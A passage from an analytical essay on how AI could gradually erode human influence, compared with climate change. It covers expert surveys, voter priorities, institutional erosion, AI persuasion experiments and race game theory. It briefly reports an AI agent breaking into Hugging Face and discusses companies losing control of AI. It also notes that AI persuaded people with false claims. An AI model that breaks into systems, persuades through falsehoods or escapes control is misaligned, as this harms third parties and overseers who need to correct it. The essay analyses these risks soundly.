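Hoes and Gilardi also found, encouragingly, that participants who read about catastrophe remained alert to present harms. Critics have argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, and Weber's Argentine farmers worried less about politics once they worried more about the weather. People might also be able to add loss of influence to their worries without dropping any of the others. But people can easily worry about two headlines at once, and a trade-off is more likely when they have to choose which problem gets their vote or their taxes.

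### How far experts agree

Experts may recognise a danger before the public does. Scientists were convinced of climate change long before most citizens were. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025.

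One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce people's control. It also covers the possibility that people will feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their own lives or become mentally weaker. This is broader than loss of influence, because it includes a person whose thinking deteriorates while her society stays as democratic as before.

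The experts could each name up to three risks that concerned them most for the next five years. Had they all picked three at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk (3 ÷ 24). These were the five most popular:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence campaigns | 22.1% |
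| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Even the top choice was picked only about twice as often as it would have been by chance, and Saeri and colleagues call the pattern "dispersion rather than consensus". Loss of agency was outside the top five, so at most about a fifth of the experts chose it. One expert who chose it predicted that it would be "highly neglected" over the next five years, even though those years might be the only chance to avoid the worst outcomes.

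The experts were asked to estimate the probability that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, assuming governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Even with these precautions, the average estimate was above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five of them. Loss of agency was not one of the five, so its average was between about 5% and 10%.

These estimates should be treated cautiously. The experts specialised in AI risk and some had volunteered, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues. The scale also suited sudden disasters better than gradual change. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. People might slowly lose influence while growing richer without any of these things happening. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it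 easier to imagine security threats reaching the thresholds than gradual social shifts doing so. The written comments support this. One expert justified a rating for loss of agency partly by citing financial losses above $10,000, and another by citing suicides linked to chatbots.

Climate scientists agree much more strongly. The IPCC calls it unequivocal that people have warmed the planet. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Saeri and colleagues asked for priorities and probabilities. Climate scientists would probably disagree too if they had to choose between floods, droughts and failed harvests as their greatest concern. The equivalent of the IPCC's finding would be agreement that AI is reducing people's influence, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask about.

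The experts reached consensus that ordinary users of AI would be extremely vulnerable if the technology concentrated power in a few hands. They disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, and Saeri and colleagues think that estimates are especially hard to calibrate for risks such as power centralisation, which have no historical record. Climate scientists had such a record in the temperature series. So a citizen who asks experts whether she is losing influence to AI will get a less united answer than one who asks whether the planet is warming, and she will have more excuse for ignoring it.

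### Agreeing with a worry and putting it first

Even a belief that nearly everyone shares may have little effect on politics. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on reducing risks from AI, argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that this is not enough because the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

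Suppose 100 voters say which issues are very important to them and which one will decide their vote.

| Issue | Very important | Decides their vote |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 90 | 40 |
| Health care | 85 | 30 |
| Crime | 80 | 26 |
| Keeping AI under human control | 80 | 4 |

Crime and AI look equally important in the first column, but a candidate could lose 26 votes by neglecting crime and only four by neglecting AI. If a campaign raised that four to 20, the pressure on candidates would grow fivefold, even though no more people thought AI was dangerous. Most of the polls above resemble the first column. Eight in ten people said they wanted human control over AI, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers, but they didn't have to give up anything to say so.

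The Public First survey is a better test because it asked people to rank their concerns for the next five years. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between major powers. In the Chapman survey, fears of AI harming politics and the economy both ranked above climate change, and a fear about AI reached the top ten for the first time in 2026. Concern about AI has risen considerably since 2023, when Reuters reported that crime and the economy were more pressing to Americans.

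These results suggest that people don't regard AI as a minor issue. They don't refute 80,000 Hours, though, because it uses a much higher standard. It thinks the necessary measures would require AI to be the country's first priority, or perhaps its second or third, and a problem can be among someone's top concerns and still come fifth. The Chapman survey also measures fear, and someone can be very frightened of a world war without basing their vote on it. 80,000 Hours is probably right that AI is not yet a top priority, but AI is closer to being one than readers of its article might suppose.

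It is unclear whether AI's rank will keep rising. More people are using AI, and in the Chapman survey heavy users worried about it less. If using AI makes people worry less, its spread could gradually reduce the concern that might have limited that spread. The correlation might instead arise because enthusiasts use AI more. In the Just Capital survey, daily users supported a pause as often as people who used AI only a few times a week, which suggests that heavier use does not reduce concern.

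Ranking AI higher among people's concerns would not necessarily help with loss of influence. 80,000 Hours advises readers who fear permanently losing control of AI to say so explicitly when they write to politicians, so that they aren't lumped in with people who have broader concerns. The same advice is sensible for anyone who fears a gradual loss of influence, because a senator who receives a thousand letters about AI escaping control will probably look for ways to prevent an escape.

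### Other fears as substitutes

People can sometimes help solve a problem without understanding it. A city that closes a coal plant because of smog also reduces carbon dioxide emissions, even if its residents have never thought about global warming. If fear for jobs, anger at data centres and alarm about hacking led to measures that also preserved people's influence, it might not matter much that few people worry about losing it.

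The coal plant is a favourable example because the smog and the carbon dioxide come from the same chimney. But a filter would remove most of the smog and leave the carbon dioxide. Popular worries about AI have remedies of both kinds:

| Concern | Remedy that could leave influence falling | Remedy that could help preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Payments to people AI has replaced | Keeping trained people in posts where they make decisions |
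| Data centres | Quieter buildings with their own power supply | Limits on how fast computing capacity grows |
| Hacking by AI agents | More secure test environments | Limits on what AI systems may decide alone |
| Harm to politics | Labels on AI-generated campaign videos | Officials and staff who can govern without AI |

Concern about jobs is the most promising substitute. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they need people's work, so a policy that kept companies dependent on workers would preserve some of the workers' power along with their wages. Theusch told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on I-35 around the clock. If the government paid displaced drivers their old wages, they would lose no income but could no longer stop deliveries by striking. This would be relative disempowerment, but a poll about jobs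 might count it as a success.

If the law instead required a human driver in every truck, the drivers could still strike, because no truck could legally move without them. But their power would now come from the law rather than from being the only ones who could drive the trucks. A government that found the strikes inconvenient could repeal the law. Protecting jobs therefore preserves influence more securely where people's work is still useful than where only a rule makes employers hire them.

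Opposition to data centres is less reliable. Residents complain about noise and higher electricity bills, and blocking a project for those reasons stops it just as effectively as blocking it to protect democracy. In that respect they resemble the city that closed its coal plant. But a developer can build in another state, or satisfy the residents with better soundproofing and a private power station. They would then have no reason to object, even if the centre runs systems that will make decisions about them.

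Responding to the fear of hacking could even reduce human influence. Companies and public agencies have a good reason not to delegate important decisions to AI systems that might break out and attack someone. If developers made the systems secure, that reason would disappear and delegation would probably increase. Securing them would still be worthwhile, since an AI system that attacks other companies is dangerous no matter who has influence. It might also help later, because a government that had trained inspectors to check whether AI systems were secure could ask them to check which decisions those systems were making.

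It would have little reason to ask unless somebody demanded it, and few people in the Just Capital survey wanted a pause to address overreliance on AI. Support for restraint is strong enough to produce laws, but most supporters could get what they want and still keep losing influence.

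## How AI could weaken the institutions that would have to respond

Even if most people noticed that they were losing influence to AI and demanded a remedy, governments, courts, journalists, researchers and voters would still have to recognise the problem, agree on what to do and enforce it. Their ability to do this is their response capacity, and it may shrink as AI spreads. If people wait for clearer evidence, their institutions may no longer be able to do much in response.

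### States that no longer need their citizens' taxes

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. In support, they cite Charles Tilly's history of European states, in which rulers became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and military service. A state that competed with its neighbours needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, so it had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

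A general strike might put less pressure on a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from taxes on what people earn and spend. A strike that halved earnings and spending would cost it 40 units. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI profits supplied 90 of the 100 units, the same strike would cost only 5, and the government could wait for the strikers to give up.

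Rulers also need people to keep order, which limits how badly they can treat the public. Soldiers and police have relatives among the public and may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove this limit, and that a government might learn to predict protests and break them up before they grew. This is a projection, since no government gets most of its revenue from AI profits or has replaced its police with machines.

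The nearest real example is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

The comparison with oil states has limits. Many of them had autocratic rulers before they had oil, so the money may have preserved autocracy rather than created it. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that citizens who control their government can also control a windfall. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and even the richest oil monarchy needs people to staff ministries and guard palaces. A state with capable enough AI might not need them, so the comparison may understate the danger.

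Comparisons with oil states may also mislead readers about who would gain. A government usually controls the oil under its own soil, whereas AI profits would go first to companies, some of them foreign. A government that depended on taxing five AI companies might be free to ignore its citizens, but it would have to keep those companies happy.

### Laws and offices that people can't challenge

Governments would have good reasons to hand administration over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to process more information than officials can, apply rules more consistently and, if people can control them, take no bribes. Citizens might see less crime and better services. But politicians might come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Since AI systems could handle far more complicated rules than people can, the law might become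 so complicated that nobody could follow it without AI.

A man who loses his housing benefit today can take the decision letter to a charity, where a volunteer looks up the rules and tells him whether the office made a mistake. If an AI system applied thousands of rules that changed every week, he might still have a right of appeal, but no person could tell him whether he had a case. The official who heard his appeal would need a second AI system to explain what the first one had done.

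His own AI adviser might help him, and would be much cheaper than a lawyer. Complexity reduces people's influence only if they can't get an adviser that works in their interests, or can't tell whether the one they have does.

Two law professors at Boston University think AI is already damaging institutions from within. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that the damage comes from using AI as its designers intended, so preventing misuse would not stop it. They describe three kinds of damage:

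- **Lost expertise.** An employee who takes over a job learns it from her predecessor and adapts it to new circumstances. If an AI system takes over instead, nobody acquires that knowledge.
- **Hidden rules.** When an insurer uses AI to decide which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that her care costs more. She can't argue with a rule she can't see, and the staff may not notice that it has become unfair.
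- **Isolation.** People who deal with software instead of colleagues have fewer chances to disagree in good faith and develop a shared purpose.

Some of this has already happened. Hartzog and Silbey cite a Dutch case in which an automated system falsely accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left them without recourse. This did not require advanced AI. But the scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021, so the country's other institutions could still respond, though too late for many of the families.

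The evidence that AI erodes expertise is more limited. Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into thinking when they used generative AI. This is a reason to worry about workers' skills, but it doesn't show that whole institutions are losing the ability to function. Hartzog and Silbey's conclusion that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions" goes well beyond this evidence.

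Part of their argument also depends on AI remaining limited. They say AI systems can only draw on the past and rarely produce original ideas, so institutions that rely on them will stop adapting. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which AI does the work so well that nobody has a reason to keep people involved. Better AI would weaken the first argument and strengthen the second. Losing trained staff is a problem in both cases, because a ministry without them can't take back the decisions it has handed to AI.

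### Companies that turn profits into political power

Companies can influence politics through lobbying, donations and bribery. Politicians may protect an important industry even without such efforts, as with fossil fuels. Companies can also shape culture by advertising or by buying the places where people get their news. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

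AI companies could use the profit from each political win to lobby for the next. Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of profit and spends 2% of it on lobbying, while a union that wants limits on automation spends 1 unit. The company wins looser rules, replaces more workers and raises its profit to 150, which increases its lobbying budget to 3 units. The union has lost half its members and can spend only 0.5. The company now outspends the union by six to one instead of two to one, although it still spends the same share of its profit on lobbying.

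Corporate lobbying is well documented, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes. The runaway process, however, is a projection. Many countries eventually passed strict tobacco laws despite the industry's money. AI companies also have rivals and customers with money of their own, some of whom may want tighter rules. The projection is more plausible if AI companies come to earn a large share of a country's income, because few other groups could then match their spending.

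### Why repairing one institution can weaken another

If AI takes over people's jobs, the government can tax the companies that own it and pay everyone a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another in this way would solve one problem by making another worse, which they call shifting the burden.

Suppose a household earns 30 units a year from work and pays 10 of them to the government in tax. After automation, it pays no tax and receives 30 from the government. Its income after tax has risen from 20 to 30, but it has lost the bargaining power it had when it could withhold its work and taxes. A minister who wanted to discourage protests could now threaten to stop the payments.

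Measures that limit one group's influence could increase another's. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would restrain ministers, but it would also make it easier for anyone who could sway voters with AI to influence policy.

People can depend on the state without losing their influence over it. Most pensioners no longer work and many depend on state payments, but politicians still court them because they vote. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and who have parents of their own. It is less clear that politicians would be as attentive if almost nobody worked.

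The warning about shifted burdens is an argument for making a basic income hard to take away, perhaps through a constitutional right that courts enforce. It is not a good argument against the income itself, since people without jobs would be even weaker if they were also poor. A government could instead give people shares in AI companies, so that their income didn't depend on ministers. But shareholders can lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

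### Learning about AI from AI

Institutions can't respond to a problem unless people can find out about it, and people increasingly find things out by asking AI. A voter deciding whether to support a law restricting AI companies might ask a chatbot made by one of them. Her newspaper may have used AI to write about the law, and her representative may have asked AI to summarise it.

Chatbots can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) describes four experiments by researchers from Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere. In the experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

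In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with either a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The researchers gave the human persuaders plenty of help. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them received about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. The AI still did better than every group:

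| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

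Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a fundraising firm that used to collect for the charity raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

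These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for long. A company might have more lasting influence through a chatbot that people consult every day, but the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

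The researchers also told the AI systems they tested to persuade people, whereas a chatbot that explains a bill to a voter normally has no such instruction. The results are good evidence that AI companies could influence opinion about themselves, but not that they are doing so. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

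Fossil fuel companies spread doubt about climate change, but a citizen who distrusted an oil company's leaflet could ask a scientist or read a newspaper with no connection to the company. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's answer about AI can do the same for now. Finding an independent check would be harder if scientists and journalists relied on the same few AI systems, because apparently independent sources could then repeat the same mistake.

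### Climate damage can also weaken the response

Fossil fuel interests have captured climate policy in many countries, so AI isn't unusual in giving companies the means to obstruct a response. Climate change can also weaken governments directly. *1.5°C*, a 2023 report by Laurie Laybourn, Henry Throp and Suzannah Sherman for the research institutes IPPR and Chatham House, describes a "doom loop" in which the consequences of warming draw attention and resources away from tackling its causes. For example, a government that has to rebuild flooded towns every year has less money to replace its power stations.

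According to Chatham House's *What the IPCC report means for global action on 1.5°C* (2023), the process can also run in reverse, because early action limits the damage and leaves governments better able to act later. The same could be true of AI. A country that kept its trained officials would find it easier to supervise the AI systems it adopted next.

Climate change and AI differ most clearly in when they weaken institutions. Floods and droughts weaken a government after they have done visible harm, and that harm gives voters a reason to demand action. AI can reduce a government's ability to respond while everything seems to be going well. For example, a benefits office that relies on AI might dismiss its last trained caseworkers in the year it receives the fewest complaints.

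The harm AI does to institutions may also differ in kind from the harm climate change does. A government impoverished by floods still needs its citizens' taxes, perhaps more than ever, while one that lived on AI profits could have plenty of money and less reason to spend it on what citizens wanted. But this difference exists only if the projections about taxes and security come true. The damage observed so far consists of lobbying, automated mistakes and some reported loss of effort. Institutions had similar problems before AI, so AI has at most made them worse.

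### How quickly the chance to respond could run out

An invented example shows why timing matters. Suppose protecting people's influence would take 20 units of effort now, rising by 5 each year as AI spreads, and institutions can currently manage 60. They can fully solve the problem until the effort required exceeds their capacity.

| What happens to capacity | Years until required effort catches up | Effort and capacity at that point |
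|---|---|---|
| It falls by 5 a year | 4 | 40 |
| It stays constant | 8 | 60 |
| It rises by 3 a year | 20 | 120 |

Capacity starts 40 units above the required effort, which rises by 5 units a year. If capacity stays constant, this margin lasts eight years. If capacity falls by 5 units a year, the margin lasts four years.

Climate damage might instead leave capacity steady for four years, then reduce it by 5 units a year once the disasters became serious. The required effort would equal capacity after six years. Capacity would fall at the same rate as in the worst AI case, but institutions would have two more years because the fall would start later.

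Stopping the fall in capacity early also gives a government more time. If it protected its remaining capacity after two years, it would still have 50 units, and the required effort would reach that level in year 6 instead of year 4. If it waited until year 3, it would have 45 units, and the required effort would reach that level in year 5.

These figures help compare delays, but they can't provide a deadline for AI. Nobody can measure response capacity on a single scale, and it could fall suddenly if a crucial office closed. Institutions past the crossing point could still do some good, just as a country that misses a climate target can still prevent further warming.

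### AI that helps institutions respond

A serious reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that AI could increase institutions' capacity to respond. It could help governments predict the effects of a policy, citizens discuss it and officials carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. They don't report tests of these proposals.

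Some evidence suggests that AI can inform citizens, which good public discussion requires. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Luettgau and others that found that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. Some of the models in the persuasion experiments were also more accurate on average than the human persuaders, although others were much less accurate. But participants felt they had learned roughly as much from false claims as from true ones, so that feeling isn't a reliable sign that they were better informed.

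AI can also help people question experts, as it helped the father in Singapore question his son's clinicians. It can help supervise large amounts of work too, as Anthropic's automated monitoring of its AI agents does. A ministry could use a similar system to find suspicious decisions that its officials wouldn't have time to look for. But both examples concern particular tasks, and improving government would require much more.

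More capable institutions may not protect people's influence. A tax office could use AI to detect fraud, predict revenue and answer every letter within a minute while becoming less accountable to taxpayers. It would help to distinguish an institution's capability from citizens' influence over it.

Suppose institutions' ability to respond and citizens' control over them both start at 60 units. AI raises ability by 3 units a year, but control falls by 5. If the response cannot exceed the lower of the two, the required effort still catches up with it after four years, just as it would if AI had not improved institutions' ability. AI would extend the time available only if it also strengthened citizens' control, for instance by helping a tenants' association find and challenge wasteful items in a city budget.

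### Whether people would really let it happen

The decline is smooth in all of these examples, but people might interrupt it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection to gradual disempowerment and to a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that the feedback loops in both scenarios only make matters worse. People appear in them almost as onlookers, although workers and voters have often resisted technologies that threatened them.

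He describes how resistance could change the outcome. People first interpret what AI is doing to them, and their interpretation can matter more than the facts. Workers who blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused may still organise against AI. Supporters of AI, including people whose jobs depend on it, then organise in response. The conflict could lead to new rules, violence or a sharp change in how companies develop the technology.

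Jedlička calls the most dramatic version a "social singularity". The more familiar "technological singularity" is a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI advances explosively. He suggests that the expectation of reaching this threshold could disrupt society first, and that the disruption might prevent AI from ever reaching it.

Workers have sometimes resisted new technology. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules about AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

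He also expects countries to diverge rather than all lose their influence in the same way. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and worker protection, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. Early decisions can also have lasting effects, as when an 1846 British law settled which railway track width would prevail.

Much of this is compatible with the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. They allow that people may resist, but argue that AI would make strikes, protests and revolutions less effective. Jedlička's historical examples fit that argument fairly well. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. Workers won many of their later gains while employers still needed them, and the screenwriters had bargaining power because studios couldn't yet make films without them.

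The objection that countries differ is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a cautious country might fall behind economically, so that the most powerful economies would be those whose citizens had the least influence. But a country can be poorer than its neighbours and still govern itself. The global loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect might not happen unless stronger countries forced cautious ones to follow them.

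Jedlička doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment. He accepts that events could follow that path for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power. He lists ways the future could branch but doesn't estimate how likely each is. His critique is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or unopposed, but it doesn't show that the opposition would succeed.

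The success of a revolt would depend heavily on when it happened. In the example where capacity falls by 5 units a year, a revolt in year 3 could still produce an adequate response, because institutions would have 45 units of capacity and need 35. An equally angry revolt in year 6 would come too late, because institutions would have only 30 units and need 50.

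## Whether fewer decision-makers and faster events make action on AI easier

Governments may have only a few years to respond well to an AI-driven loss of influence. They might act faster than they have on climate change, because fewer companies are involved and the harm can be easier to trace. If so, the climate record is too pessimistic a guide to how quickly they can act on AI.

### A problem with fewer people in charge

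Nearly everyone causes some greenhouse gas emissions, and no committee could contact all the world's farmers, drivers and power stations. By contrast, only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier models. Democratic committee leaders in the House of Representatives asked five companies to notify Congress within 48 hours of detecting an AI safety incident, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*

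Frontier models also need specialised chips, which few companies can make. The US government controls the sale of the best ones to China. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to deal with a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One department can therefore affect AI development on another continent by changing one rule, but it has no such power over coal because many countries can mine their own.

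AI can also cause sudden incidents that people can trace to a particular company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). After a flood, by contrast, scientists can estimate how much warming raised the odds, but every emitter shares the blame.

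These are real advantages, but a small industry can also lobby more effectively. Owners of fossil fuel assets had the advantage in the 1980s partly because they were few and well organised. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none of the chips had shipped. A single point of control helps a government restrict AI, but it also means a company has to persuade only that government to loosen the restriction.

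### Ojanen's eight attributes

*Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems* (Ojanen, 2024) compares the risks of climate change and AI across eight attributes that affect how well governments can manage them. It concludes that climate change might be the harder long-term problem because the conflict between generations is more evident. Cutting emissions burdens people today for a benefit that will go largely to people who aren't born yet, whereas a government that prevented an AI disaster in the 2030s would mostly be protecting its own voters.

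Ojanen warns that climate change and AI could both have irreversible effects, for instance if warming crossed a tipping point or advanced AI systems pursued goals their developers never intended. He recommends precaution in both cases and does not regard AI as an easy problem.

His conclusion is about the risks of AI in general. Applying his eight attributes to the gradual loss of influence gives a more mixed picture:

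| Attribute | Climate change | Loss of influence to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific certainty | Scientists agree that people are warming the planet | Researchers have no agreed measure of influence |
| Spatiality | Emissions anywhere warm the whole planet | Many effects stay in the country that delegates |
| Temporality | Much of the damage comes decades after the emissions | Harm could come within a working life, but after years of benefits |
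| Linearity | Warming rises roughly in step with total carbon dioxide | Delegation may seem harmless until several institutions depend on AI |
| Path dependence | Power stations last for decades | Lost skills are hard to replace |
| Accountability | Billions of people share the blame | Blame is clear for a cyberattack but not for gradual delegation |
| Capacity to address | Climate damage strains institutions | Institutions may weaken as AI spreads |
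| Costs | High, but falling as clean energy gets cheaper | Low for some offices, high for companies whose rivals delegate |

AI looks easier than climate on spatiality, because a country can protect much of its citizens' influence without waiting for others, but harder on certainty and capacity. Ojanen's argument that AI involves less conflict between generations is persuasive for sudden disasters but much less so for a slow loss of influence. One generation could enjoy cheap, efficient services for forty years and leave its grandchildren with institutions they can't steer. That conflict would be less evident than the one over climate, since the first generation might not know it was leaving a problem behind.

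### Why an AI race might not calm down

Having few decision-makers helps only if they have reason to cooperate. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that those racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) have no such reason. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. The post ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for each of two players and for humanity as a whole.

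In the short run, it treats climate change as a free-rider problem. As damage mounts, a stable climate becomes the best outcome for everyone, and the ranking changes. Each cell below gives the rank for one country, then for the others, then for humanity:

| Climate change in the long run | Others cut emissions | Others pollute |
|---|---|---|
| **One country cuts emissions** | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 3, 2 |
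| **One country pollutes** | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

The country gets its best outcome by cutting its emissions when the others cut theirs, but does better by polluting if they pollute. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and must trust one another not to run off after a hare. Countries could still fail to cooperate because they don't trust one another, but once they all cooperate, none of them gains by cheating.

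The post argues that the ranking for AGI stays the same however long the players wait:

| AGI race | Player B holds back | Player B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player A holds back** | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2 |
| **Player A races** | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

If B holds back, A prefers winning the race (4, its best outcome) to sharing a safe outcome (3). If B races, A prefers racing too (2) to being left behind (1, its worst). B reasons the same way, so both race, which is the second-worst outcome for each of them and the worst for humanity.

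Cheating by overfishing brings less reward as the fish run out for everyone, but a lead gained by cheating in AI doesn't run out and may grow. Fishermen can also see that their nets are empty, while a company may not know that its rival has neglected safety.

The post's optimism about climate change is questionable. In the earlier free-riding example, each cut would have to become more than three times as valuable before a country would act alone. Past damage makes cuts more valuable only if it means that the next cut will prevent more damage. Emissions are still at about their record level more than thirty years after the first climate treaty, so any change from one game to the other has been slow.

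The post's pessimism about AI depends on the race happening only once. Climate negotiators meet repeatedly, so a country that cheats one year can expect a response the next. According to the post, the first company to build AGI could lock in its advantage, leaving no second round. But AI companies have so far released new models every few months and repeatedly overtaken one another. If that continued, they would have many chances to reward rivals that show restraint or punish those that don't.

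### Whether the winner keeps control

The post acknowledges another weakness in its argument. A company gets the top prize only if it can control what it builds, and racing may leave it less time to make sure it can.

The payoff from racing depends heavily on whether the winner keeps control of its AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that two companies each get 60 if both hold back. If one wins the race and keeps control, it gets 100 and its rival gets 0. If the winner loses control, both get −100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

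| Chance the winner keeps control | Race while rival holds back | Hold back while rival holds back | Race while rival races | Hold back while rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 60 | 35 | −10 |
| 70% | 40 | 60 | 5 | −30 |
| 50% | 0 | 60 | −25 | −50 |

At 90%, a company does better by racing no matter what its rival does, as in the post's matrix. Below 80%, it does better by holding back if its rival also holds back. The race then becomes a stag hunt, and no one has to wait for damage to accumulate first.

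But a company that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, even at 50%. Holding back wouldn't protect it, because it would suffer if its rival lost control. Evidence that AI is hard to control makes cooperation possible, but each company also needs some assurance that the other will hold back. The post suggests monitoring the computing power that companies use, since large training runs are one of the few parts of AI development that outsiders might be able to detect.

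The escape of OpenAI's agents is the kind of evidence that could change companies' minds about racing, but it could also encourage them to continue. A developer that repairs the flaw and carries on may decide that its chance of keeping control is now 90% instead of 70%, which would make racing the better choice again.

Who keeps control is only part of the problem for the rest of society, because people could lose influence even to AI systems that obeyed their owners perfectly. Making AI more obedient would reduce the risk of the −100 outcome but would not prevent that loss.

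### Training models and using them

The case for optimism is mainly about building frontier models, but loss of influence happens when people use them. More than a billion people and millions of organisations can now hand decisions to AI. As with climate change, many small decisions add up to a result that nobody chose.

A pause in training might therefore do little to slow delegation. Suppose today's models could make 40% of an insurance company's decisions, but the company has handed over only 10% and adds five percentage points a year. If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, the company could keep delegating at the same pace for six years before it reached 40%.

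A long pause would still help, though a pause of a few weeks would give regulators almost no time. A six-year pause would keep the company at 40%, when a better model might have taken it to 90%, and would give regulators time to decide which decisions should stay with people.

Governments could also influence AI's many users by regulating its few developers. Under the ozone treaty, millions of households owned refrigerators, but governments restricted the chemicals and left manufacturers to redesign the product. A government could similarly require AI companies to block certain uses, such as sentencing defendants, or to keep records that customers could use to challenge a decision.

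This would work less well for AI than for refrigerators. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without the developer's involvement. A developer also can't easily tell what its customers do with an answer. A bank that asks a model to assess a loan application sends the same request whether a loan officer reads the assessment carefully or accepts it without looking.

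Regulators would have to visit the bank to find out, and there are many thousands of banks, hospitals and public agencies. Regulators who want to stop dangerous training can watch a few companies, but preserving people's influence requires something more like a system of workplace inspection, which takes much longer to build.

### What companies did in 2026

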